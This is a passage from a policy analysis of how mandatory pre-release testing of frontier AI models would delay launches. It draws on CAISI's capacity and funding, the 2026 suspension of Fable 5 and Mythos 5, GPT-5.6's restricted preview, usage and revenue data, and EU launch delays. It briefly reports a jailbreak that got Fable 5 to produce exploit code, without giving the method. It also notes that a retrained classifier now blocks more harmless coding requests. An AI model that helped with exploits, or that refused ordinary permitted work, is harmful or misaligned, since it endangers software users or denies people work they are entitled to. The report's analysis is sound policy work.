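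Models probably wouldn't arrive independently either, because competitors have good reason to answer each other's launches. Clustered arrivals would lengthen the wait. If all six models arrived on the same day, three teams would start on three of them and the other three would wait a month. Under a rule that covered all four of Google DeepMind's autumn models, Google DeepMind alone would have occupied an average of 2.4 teams at 30 days per test.

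The wait thus depends far more on how close the testers are to full capacity than on how long any single test takes. With two-week tests, three teams would almost eliminate the queue. Exempting cheaper variants and small updates would do the same by halving the number of models to test.

### Who could do the testing

CAISI is the obvious candidate. In March 2026 it had 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. The agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, allow testing before and after release. Since CAISI dates from 2024, 40 evaluations work out at four or five a quarter, not far short of Chilson's six models.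 But nothing suggests that each took a team 30 days, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that at least one was of a Chinese model, DeepSeek.

Testing American models before release is also only part of CAISI's job. *Careers at CAISI*, a page published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seventeen tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan, including developing voluntary standards and analysing global competition. The page describes six teams, none of which was hiring at the end of September.

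CAISI has about $15 million this year, of which $10 million is its regular appropriation and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its own page. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) puts it at about eight times, mostly because it leaves out the loan. Transformer also reports that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

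CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The White House removed director Collin Burns in April, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, left within months, and the director of NIST became acting head, as CyberScoop reported. Formally, CAISI still reports to the NIST director. But in October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the administration had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office.

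A move that took three people away from testing would lengthen any queue, because three people are at least a tenth of CAISI's staff as of March. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could politicise safety decisions, and a mandatory queue would add the decision of whose model to test first. Others expect the move to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

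Private evaluators could do some of the testing. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free model access. Donors have paid for METR to hire researchers and turn contractors into full-time staff, but it is still short of people. Many of its plans require the capacity to run many more evaluations than it has in the past, according to its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. METR's work inside Anthropic and the outside audits that six companies have promised will probably draw on the same small pool of specialists. Companies can also supply parts of a test in advance. For example, Scale AI worked with CAISI to build a set of chemistry tests called DualChem, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

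### Paying for more teams

Almost everyone involved says that CAISI needs more money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to provide it, and Kratsios told Congress in January that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop (2026). A House bill would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million, the most the appropriations committee allows, while a broader draft bill would authorise $100 million. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, partly for rapid testing of frontier systems, but prepared that request before the release of Mythos. IFP, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $26 million for a minimal version of its assigned work and $84 million for all of it.

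IFP also suggests using money that NIST already has, letting other agencies buy evaluations from CAISI, and creating a foundation to channel support from industry and philanthropists to CAISI. A compulsory fee on developers would be steadier than donations, and drug companies already pay such fees for faster review. If the law set the fee, a developer couldn't withhold it from a tester whose findings it disliked, which would avoid part of the problem that makes METR refuse company money.

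IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year and adds allowances for overheads, contracts and computing. On those figures, four teams of five (the team size is an assumption, since tests differ) would cost about $9 million a year before support staff, or roughly $380,000 per release at 24 releases a year. Even if fees covered IFP's entire $84 million, the charge would be $3.5 million per release.

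Developers could easily afford this. Salvador and colleagues cite a report that Meta offered individual AI researchers pay packages of up to $1.5 billion. A package of that size would fund IFP's fully equipped CAISI for almost 18 years. On this view, if the United States is worried about losing weeks to China, it could remove most of the waiting by funding CAISI at that level.

The price may be misleading because IFP's $350,000 figure is based on a salary of $195,200, the most the ordinary federal pay scale allows. Salvador and colleagues report that the median software engineer in the industry earns over $500,000, and that recruits from AI companies would usually also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Matching the industry's median salary would raise the cost of four teams to about $23 million, which is still small, but ordinary federal pay rules don't allow salaries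 that high.

Even expedited government hiring routinely takes three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025). At Chilson's pace, six to twelve more models would arrive in that time. Classified tests also require staff with a security clearance, often of a kind that only US citizens can obtain, and CAISI employs only citizens. Salvador and colleagues write that most employees of AI developers are foreign nationals, so these requirements exclude much of the most experienced workforce. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* calls the shortage of suitable government staff urgent and announces a fellowship to place experts in federal offices quickly.

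The people who run tests will probably have to keep designing new ones. METR's time-horizon tasks are already close to saturation, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of them, and METR is building a replacement. IFP, by contrast, expects the shortage to ease somewhat once CAISI has built its tests, because the tests could be used for many years before needing major updates and the engineers could move on to running them.

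The shortage need not be permanent. Salvador and colleagues propose exempting a small number of AI experts from the normal hiring and pay rules, as the Pentagon already can for some specialists. They also note that the government's Tech Force, a programme of one- to two-year technical posts, drew over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, though that figure doesn't show how many of those people could test frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have technical staff and secure facilities. It acknowledges that putting an extra assessor between developers and agencies takes time. Much testing, such as METR's software tasks, needs no security clearance. A law could therefore reserve cleared staff for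 the classified part of a test and let other evaluators do the rest.

More testing teams would have to be in place before mandatory testing began, because a queue that forms in the first months is slow to clear. A deadline could protect developers in the meantime. OpenAI has proposed a mandatory CAISI evaluation that lets a developer release its model if CAISI doesn't finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that such a requirement is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. Under OpenAI's proposal, a shortage of testers wouldn't delay any release for long, but some models would reach the public before CAISI had finished testing them.

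## What happened when two American releases were held back in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government interrupted two frontier model releases within two weeks. Anthropic had already launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when a Commerce Department order led it to switch both off for everyone. OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 when officials asked it to start with a small group of approved companies. Both steps held up frontier models, though neither was a mandatory test of the kind under debate. Usage and revenue figures are available for the weeks that followed.

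### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the version for general use, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities at once.

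Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The scramble ended with a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. From that moment Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everybody. Its older models stayed available.

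Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it reports blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A department spokesman, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the department had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

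How much danger the order averted is unclear. Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If that is right, the withdrawal prevented very little. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and Rasser notes that the technical details of Amazon's claims remain unclear, as does whether any third party checked them. Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, and Rasser acknowledges that some would call the June order retaliation.

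The legal basis was uncertain too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Rasser cites an analysis in the *Harvard Law Review* that points out that when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's legal authority.

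These events don't show how long a test takes. Fable 5 had already been tested and was on the market when the order came. The 18 days before the order was lifted included a dispute over evidence, the training of a classifier, CAISI's tests and much negotiation, and nobody has published how long each took. A scheduled test before launch might not have prevented the withdrawal, since the government had taken part in the earlier testing and Amazon's report still came as a surprise.

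The episode is more informative about where a test sets its pass mark than about how long the test takes. Anthropic objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, as a general standard, "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every safeguard in the industry has such gaps. That seems correct, because if no model can pass, the delay never ends, however fast the testers work. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these if weaker models could do the same work. Developers may make their own scale too lenient, but a regulator could set its own thresholds on it.

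### GPT-5.6 starts with about 20 companies

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, made the request to OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman on 24 June and, according to a source, wanted to make sure every relevant part of government had tested and approved the model.

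OpenAI complied two days later. About 20 companies got access, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had already spent several weeks looking for weaknesses, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. This testing included attacks by outside experts and automated attacks on the safeguards that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

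CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Late on Tuesday 7 July, the company announced that all three models would launch publicly on Thursday 9 July.

The added delay is unusually clear in this case. Altman wrote on 26 June that the limited preview replaced an open launch planned for the same day, so D was 13 days, about as long as METR spent testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. But this is only one case, and the review was improvised because the agencies had not finished designing their process. OpenAI had also been working with the administration since before the Fable order, which may have shortened the wait. The 13 days were not entirely lost, since OpenAI used the preview to find out whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. Nothing published suggests that its researchers stopped work on the next model,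 so the review seems to have delayed the release but not the development of new models.

### Voluntary review or licensing?

OpenAI said it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default, but critics thought it already had. In August the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the president now decided what standards a frontier model must meet, who got early access and when the public could have it. It argued that these steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and the threat of the same treatment made the request hard to refuse. The administration then completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August and reportedly kept the text secret.

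The White House rejected this description. After Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported a "green light" for the July launch, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited Trump's order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing.

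That may well be right as a matter of law. OpenAI could have launched on 26 June without breaking any published rule. But doing so might have been risky, because the Commerce Department had just taken a competitor's best model off the market with a letter sent on a Friday afternoon. Lutnick also reportedly wanted to see the model "approved", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there was nothing to approve. Still, the critics can't explain everything by fear of similar treatment, because OpenAI was already cooperating before the Fable order.

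The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to write the rules, with public disclosure and access to the courts. It worries that a secret process would allow favouritism. The government could, it writes, give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's release while letting through one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. Anthropic similarly says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and that the June directive did not meet that standard.

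These events complicate the case against mandatory testing. In May David Sacks had warned that voluntary review would turn into licensing in practice. By the end of June something like that had happened, but through export controls, which existed before any review scheme did. American developers could not release models whenever they liked in the summer of 2026, although the argument about delay usually assumes that they can without a mandatory test. Compared with the controls they actually faced, a test with a known length and a published standard might add less delay than the formula suggests, or even remove some.

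### Did customers move to Chinese models?

The most widely available usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from many companies and counts the tokens those models process. *Quantitative Analysis*, an article on the Fable ban, used OpenRouter's data to calculate each company's share of the tokens that users sent in June.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
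|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

According to the article, Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points in two weeks, and most of them went to GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai released the newest of these, GLM-5.2, on 16 June as an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. In this simple account, Washington removed the best American model and its customers moved to a Chinese one.

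The numbers are weak evidence for it. The 20.7% is from the week Fable 5 launched, and Anthropic's share had been 19.1% the week before. OpenRouter's total traffic also grew, from roughly 24 trillion tokens in the week before the launch to 32 trillion in the last full week of the ban. Anthropic's traffic therefore rose by around a fifth between those weeks, from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion.

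The five Chinese developers in the table did not gain as a group either. Their share of tokens fell from 67.6% in the week of the launch to 65.8% two weeks later. Z.ai rose while DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent fell, so much of GLM's new traffic may have come from other Chinese models. Developers outside the table gained nearly five points over the same two weeks, and some of them may be Chinese. Swings of this size are also common. MiniMax gained 3.6 points in one week of June and lost 4.0 the next, without any government intervention.

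The daily figures fit the story even less well. In the three days after Fable 5 went offline, 13 to 15 June, GLM's traffic was between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, below its usual 63 billion. It jumped to 262 billion on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion the next day. Users seem to have responded to the launch rather than to Fable's absence. That would be normal, since Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, found that new models on OpenRouter attract large-scale testing, after which token use surges. GLM-5.2 was also a strong model. It ranked second to Fable 5 on one leaderboard for web development, and the programmer Simon Willison found nine providers offering it through OpenRouter. Fable's absence may have increased the interest, but the two causes can't be separated with these data.

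The shares themselves have problems. GLM's starting share was between 1.5% and 2%, not zero, because it already handled 63 billion tokens a day. In the first two weeks, the eight developers' shares add up to almost exactly 100%, which leaves no room for the many others on the service. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) puts Anthropic lower, at about 12% in April, and Minevich's *The AI 'death zone' is here* (2026) gives about the same share for the summer. *Quantitative Analysis* counted only prompts, whereas OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) also counts the models' answers. The shares may still show the correct direction of the June changes, even if their levels are wrong.

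OpenRouter warns that its rankings do not cover the whole market or the use of developers' own services, and that tokens do not measure spending. These limits matter a lot for Anthropic, which sells directly to large companies. Minevich reports that Anthropic had about 12% of the tokens on OpenRouter but roughly half of the spending.

### A longer rise, driven by price

Chinese models had been gaining on OpenRouter long before June. By Codesota's count, their share rose from 15% to 52% in the year to mid-April 2026, while Anthropic's fell from about 25% to 12%. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) says that they overtook American models in a week in February, and that price, not capability, drove the change. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens, compared with $5.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Minevich, and Xiaomi cut some of its prices by as much as 99% in May.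 Minevich also reports that by mid-July Chinese models were handling 58% of the tokens that American firms sent through OpenRouter.

Vercel, which runs a similar routing service, saw the same thing before either American release was held back. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) shows DeepSeek's share of tokens rising from under 1% to 17% during May, while its share of spending stayed near 1%. American developers' loss of market share is a real problem, but it began in the winter and follows prices, so a shorter review would not solve it.

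Later rankings show no sign of lasting harm to GPT-5.6. In mid-September the most used model on OpenRouter was GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three models whose release had been delayed by 13 days. Z.ai kept much of what it had gained. In the first week of November it had 7.4% of requests and Anthropic had 5.8%, although shares of requests are not directly comparable with shares of tokens. Z.ai's requests had just fallen by 38% in one week, so gains on a routing service can reverse quickly.

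### Spending and revenue

Spending figures come closer to what developers care about, and they do show an effect in June. Hammond (2026) reported in the *Financial Times* article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit" that month, largely because of the government's decision, and has since rebounded. The company's annualised revenue (a month's sales scaled up to a year) rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

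Vercel's data fit that account. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's service was 65% in May, 61% in June and 65% in July, according to two editions of Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Total spending rose by 27% in June, so customers still paid Anthropic about 19% more than in May. In July they paid it about 46% more. The withdrawal may have contributed to the dip in June, but Anthropic's share was also 61% in April, when nothing was blocked.

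Businesses bought less of Fable 5 than expected after it returned. Ramp, a payments company that tracks what American firms spend on AI, found in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in the month after its return, and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. It brought in about three quarters as much money as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) reported that Fable 5's share was still around 11% in late August.

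The analysts and investors Hammond spoke to mostly blamed Fable 5's price, rather than the ban, for putting customers off. The model cost $10 per million input tokens, twice as much as Sol, and older models could do most of what businesses needed. Political uncertainty had become a secondary factor. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, also blamed rules on keeping customers' data, which the article attributes to the administration. On 12 June, however, Anthropic had described its 30-day retention of Fable data as its own policy, adopted to investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that it had real downsides with customers.

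OpenAI's delay had even less visible effect. Its annualised revenue grew by 35% between the start of July and late August, to over $40 billion, and Hammond's sources credit the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI might have earned some of the added revenue two weeks sooner, but there is no sign that customers who had to wait switched permanently to another product. Competition from Sol also seems to have changed how Anthropic sold Fable 5. Anthropic had planned to remove the model from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, but from 20 July it included Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thinks that Sol made the original plan untenable.

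Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the order, which limits what can be inferred from these figures. *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester, which judged the direct loss to be limited because companies had not yet built the model deeply into their systems. Withdrawing a model that thousands of firms had relied on for a year would cause much larger losses. Testing before launch avoids losses of this kind because firms do not yet depend on the model.

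### Customers and defenders who could not plan

The two delays were similar in length, but one was much harder to plan around. Altman told his staff in advance that the full launch might follow a couple of weeks after the preview, and it did. Customers of Fable 5 had no date. On 18 June, bettors on Polymarket put the chance of Americans regaining access by 1 July at about 38%, and the chance of the ban on foreigners ending by 30 June at about 25%, according to the newsletter *One Fable was capped, thousands will bloom*. They thought the actual outcome unlikely less than two weeks before it happened. A firm can schedule work around a known wait of 13 or even 30 days, but with only odds of one in three to go on, it can do little except arrange a substitute.

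The order also harmed the people it was presumably meant to protect. Partners used Mythos 5 to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them, and all of them lost access for two weeks. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for the rest of its partners, including those abroad. Nobody has published a count of the vulnerabilities that went unpatched during that time, so the size of this harm is unknown. Some of it lasted beyond the ban, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. OpenAI similarly complained that a process like its limited preview keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. The complaint is weaker in OpenAI's case, because defenders had never had access to GPT-5.6 and a review can let selected defenders in first.

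Foreign customers had the most reason to feel exposed, because the order singled them out. Nolan (2026), in *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end*, reported from a technology conference in Paris the following week that the shutdown had become a stark example of Europe's dependence on American technology. *Quantitative Analysis* relays advice from the Cloud Security Alliance that companies should check for export-control risks before they buy AI services. The paper also tracked discussions on Hacker News and Reddit, where anger at the government peaked on the day of the order and then faded. By 2 July, complaints about Anthropic had overtaken complaints about the government. Many concerned the terms on which Fable 5 came back, with a weekly usage cap and extra charges to follow. Those terms were Anthropic's own commercial decisions.

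## What does a delayed release cost a developer and its users?

Sales figures from the summer of 2026 mix the effect of waiting with the effects of prices, rival launches and usage caps. The cost of waiting is easier to estimate after separating four things that a late release can do:

- It postpones sales. Customers who would have started paying on 1 July start on 15 July.
- It loses some sales for good, because customers who buy from a rival in the meantime may stay there.
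- It shortens the model's time at the top, if a better competitor still arrives on schedule.
- It makes users wait for the benefits, such as cheaper software or faster research.

A test that only one company had to pass could cause all four effects. If every company has to wait equally long, customers can't switch to a rival's new model in the meantime. Each model also stays in the lead for as long as it otherwise would, because the competitor that eventually overtakes it is two weeks late too. But sales still start later, and users still wait. Users may even lose more than if the rule delayed only one company, since no competitor can offer them anything equally new.

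A company will wait longer if its model arrives when the testers are busy, and some of its rivals may not have to wait at all. The White House's voluntary framework of August 2026 covers only closed models, not open-weight ones, according to Axios. A law with the same gap would let customers move to open models, including Chinese ones, while a closed model waited. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysts' note, argues that open models don't replicate the integration and support that keep the largest customers. If so, the developer of a closed model would mostly risk losing customers who buy on price.

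### Two weeks of revenue

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $40 billion, roughly OpenAI's level in late August 2026, and a new model adds 10% to it from the day of launch. A 14-day delay then pushes back

$40 billion × 10% × 14/365 ≈ $153 million.

How much of that the company really loses depends on what its customers and competitors do. The table adds some further assumptions.

| What happens | Cost to the developer |
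|---|---|
| The model sells for six months as planned, only 14 days later, and capital costs 10% a year | $8 million |
| The model's successor arrives on the original date, so 14 days of added sales never happen | $153 million |
| As in the row above, and 10% of the new business goes to a rival for a year | About $550 million |
| 14 days of added sales never happen, and 2% of existing business leaves for a year | About $950 million |

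Losing customers permanently would hurt a developer far more than the wait. If 4% of its new business went to competitors for a year, that would cost it as much as losing all new business for two weeks.

The 10% is a guess. If the launch of GPT-5.6 had immediately caused all of OpenAI's 35% growth in July and August, the 13-day delay would have pushed back about $370 million in revenue. The real figure is probably well below that, because customers take time to adopt a model and OpenAI was growing anyway.

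Evidence is mixed on how easily customers switch developers. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls the company's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", so many customers could leave. PitchBook's analysts point out that Anthropic's coding tool is built into customers' systems, so replacing it takes more than choosing another model. Sacra's *Anthropic* shows the company's quarterly growth falling from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', and to problems over data retention. That suggests a company can lose business by being behind for a whole quarter, but it's weaker evidence that a two-week delay would have the same effect, particularly if rivals are delayed too.

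PitchBook puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to 12 months. A two-week delay would take up 4% to 8% of that. But Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks that autumn, and a model that stays on top for only six weeks would lose a third of its time there to the same delay.

Lost revenue also overstates the developer's loss, because serving customers takes computing power. Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter but made no profit because of computing costs, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A developer that can use its chips for something else during a delay saves part of that cost. If the chips sit idle, it loses nearly the full $153 million.

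Developers seldom publish what it costs to train a single model. Assuming the model in the example cost $1 billion, the $153 million in deferred revenue would be about 15% of that. SpaceX's prospectus provides a firmer comparison, a contract to supply computing for $1.25 billion a month. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, identifies the customer as Anthropic. The $153 million would pay for less than four days of that contract. The developer has already spent the training money by the time of a pre-release test, so a delay only postpones the return on it. The $8 million in the table already reflects that postponement.

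The loss to users is harder to estimate. If they valued the new model at twice what they paid for it, the two-week delay in the example would cost them another $153 million. The new model would be worth far more than twice its price for some uses and almost nothing for others, since the previous model stays available.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic chose a much longer delay than two weeks, though no law required it to. Its staff had been using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview since 24 February. On 7 April the company announced in its *System Card* (2026) that it would not make the model generally available, largely because Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. According to a footnote, Anthropic's own policy for dangerous models, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this decision.

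Anthropic instead staged the release, giving access to a small group first and widening it step by step. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 more organisations that maintain critical software. About 150 others joined in early June, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. The public got Fable 5, a comparable model with new safeguards, on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in those safeguards.

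Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May. If releasing Mythos would have raised that by the same assumed 10%, waiting 63 days would have cost the company about $810 million in sales. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in credits for the partners' use of the model. The delay clearly wasn't ruinous, since revenue more than doubled that quarter, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion by Sacra's figures. But it may well have been expensive, because sales might have grown faster with Mythos on the market. Safety may not have been the only motive, since a company short of chips also has commercial reasons to limit access to a large model.

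A developer that withholds a model loses sales but can still use it in its own research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos, did not plan to release it, and was not slowing development broadly.

A badly designed review could take that help away. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes reports that the August framework holds submitted models in high-security environments for up to 30 days, during which "employees would be limited from accessing models". If that means a company's researchers can't use their own best model for a month, the review delays development as well as release, and none of the figures above account for the slower development. The framework's text is secret, so it is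 unclear how strict the limit is.

### Later launches in the European Union

Europe has a longer record of late launches. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% came to the EU later than to the United States or never came, compared with 7% for the UK. The web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model available, reached the EU 71 days late, though developers there could build on it through the API from the first day.

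The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases in the two markets to regulation, mainly data protection law and its application to training on personal data. They found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but its rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

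Delays for consumer products have been longer. Meta's chatbots reached Europe 18 months after their American launch, and Llama 4 came out everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Euronews (2025) reported that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, took nine months to reach the EU and then launched in only eight of the 27 member states. The companies cited legal uncertainty or regulatory burden. Experts who spoke to Euronews (2024) suspected that delay could also be a way to pressure European policymakers.

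In June 2026 Apple said that the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access, prevented it from offering its new Siri AI on European iPhones and iPads. A European Commission spokesman replied that the act did not stop Apple and that the decision was Apple's alone. Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, reports that Apple had wanted 18 months to phase in access for other assistants and gave no launch date. When a company can choose between complying now and launching later, the law and the company both contribute to the delay, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributes.

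None of these gaps came from a test for dangerous capabilities, so they can't show how long such a test would delay an American launch. But one law can affect sellers very differently. Meta, for example, delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, more than twice the overall rate. A testing law could be just as uneven if some companies prepared for it better than others.

Delays also became rarer over time, and the researchers found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. They suggest that clearer guidance from regulators, the companies' growing experience and stronger commercial motives may have helped. By then, the models that most Europeans couldn't get, such as Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, were limited to selected users everywhere.

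Europeans disagree about how much delays matter. CEPA quotes Vera Jourová, then an EU commissioner, accepting that a technology might arrive one or two months, or even half a year, later than elsewhere. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, says policymakers should weigh delays when they design rules. His team measured how long users waited, but not what they lost by waiting.

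### Does review favour the largest companies?

A cost that OpenAI would barely notice could put a start-up out of business. The fee of $3.5 million per release that would pay for a fully equipped CAISI is less than 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $40 billion, but over 17% for one that brings in $20 million. Voica, a former Meta employee now at a smaller firm, asked DW in a discussion of European rules how a company like his would cope if Meta, Google and Microsoft can't, even with their large legal and compliance teams.

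The secrecy of the White House framework probably puts smaller and open-source developers at a further disadvantage, because a company can't prepare for a threshold it hasn't seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed the framework only to selected companies, and that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that decide which models the framework covers. More than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that confidentiality disadvantages smaller and open-source labs. Publishing the rules would remove most of that disadvantage while keeping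 the test.

Supporters of testing reply that small firms would be exempt. Amodei's proposal, for example, covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This answers most of the objection about fees, since a company that can pay for a frontier training run can usually pay for a test. The reply is weaker if the law sets its threshold by capability instead of computing power, because an efficient newcomer that reached the frontier cheaply could be covered too. Lawmakers have yet to agree on where to set such thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes disagreement among countries and American states over definitions and scope, and notes that such details have blocked legislation before.

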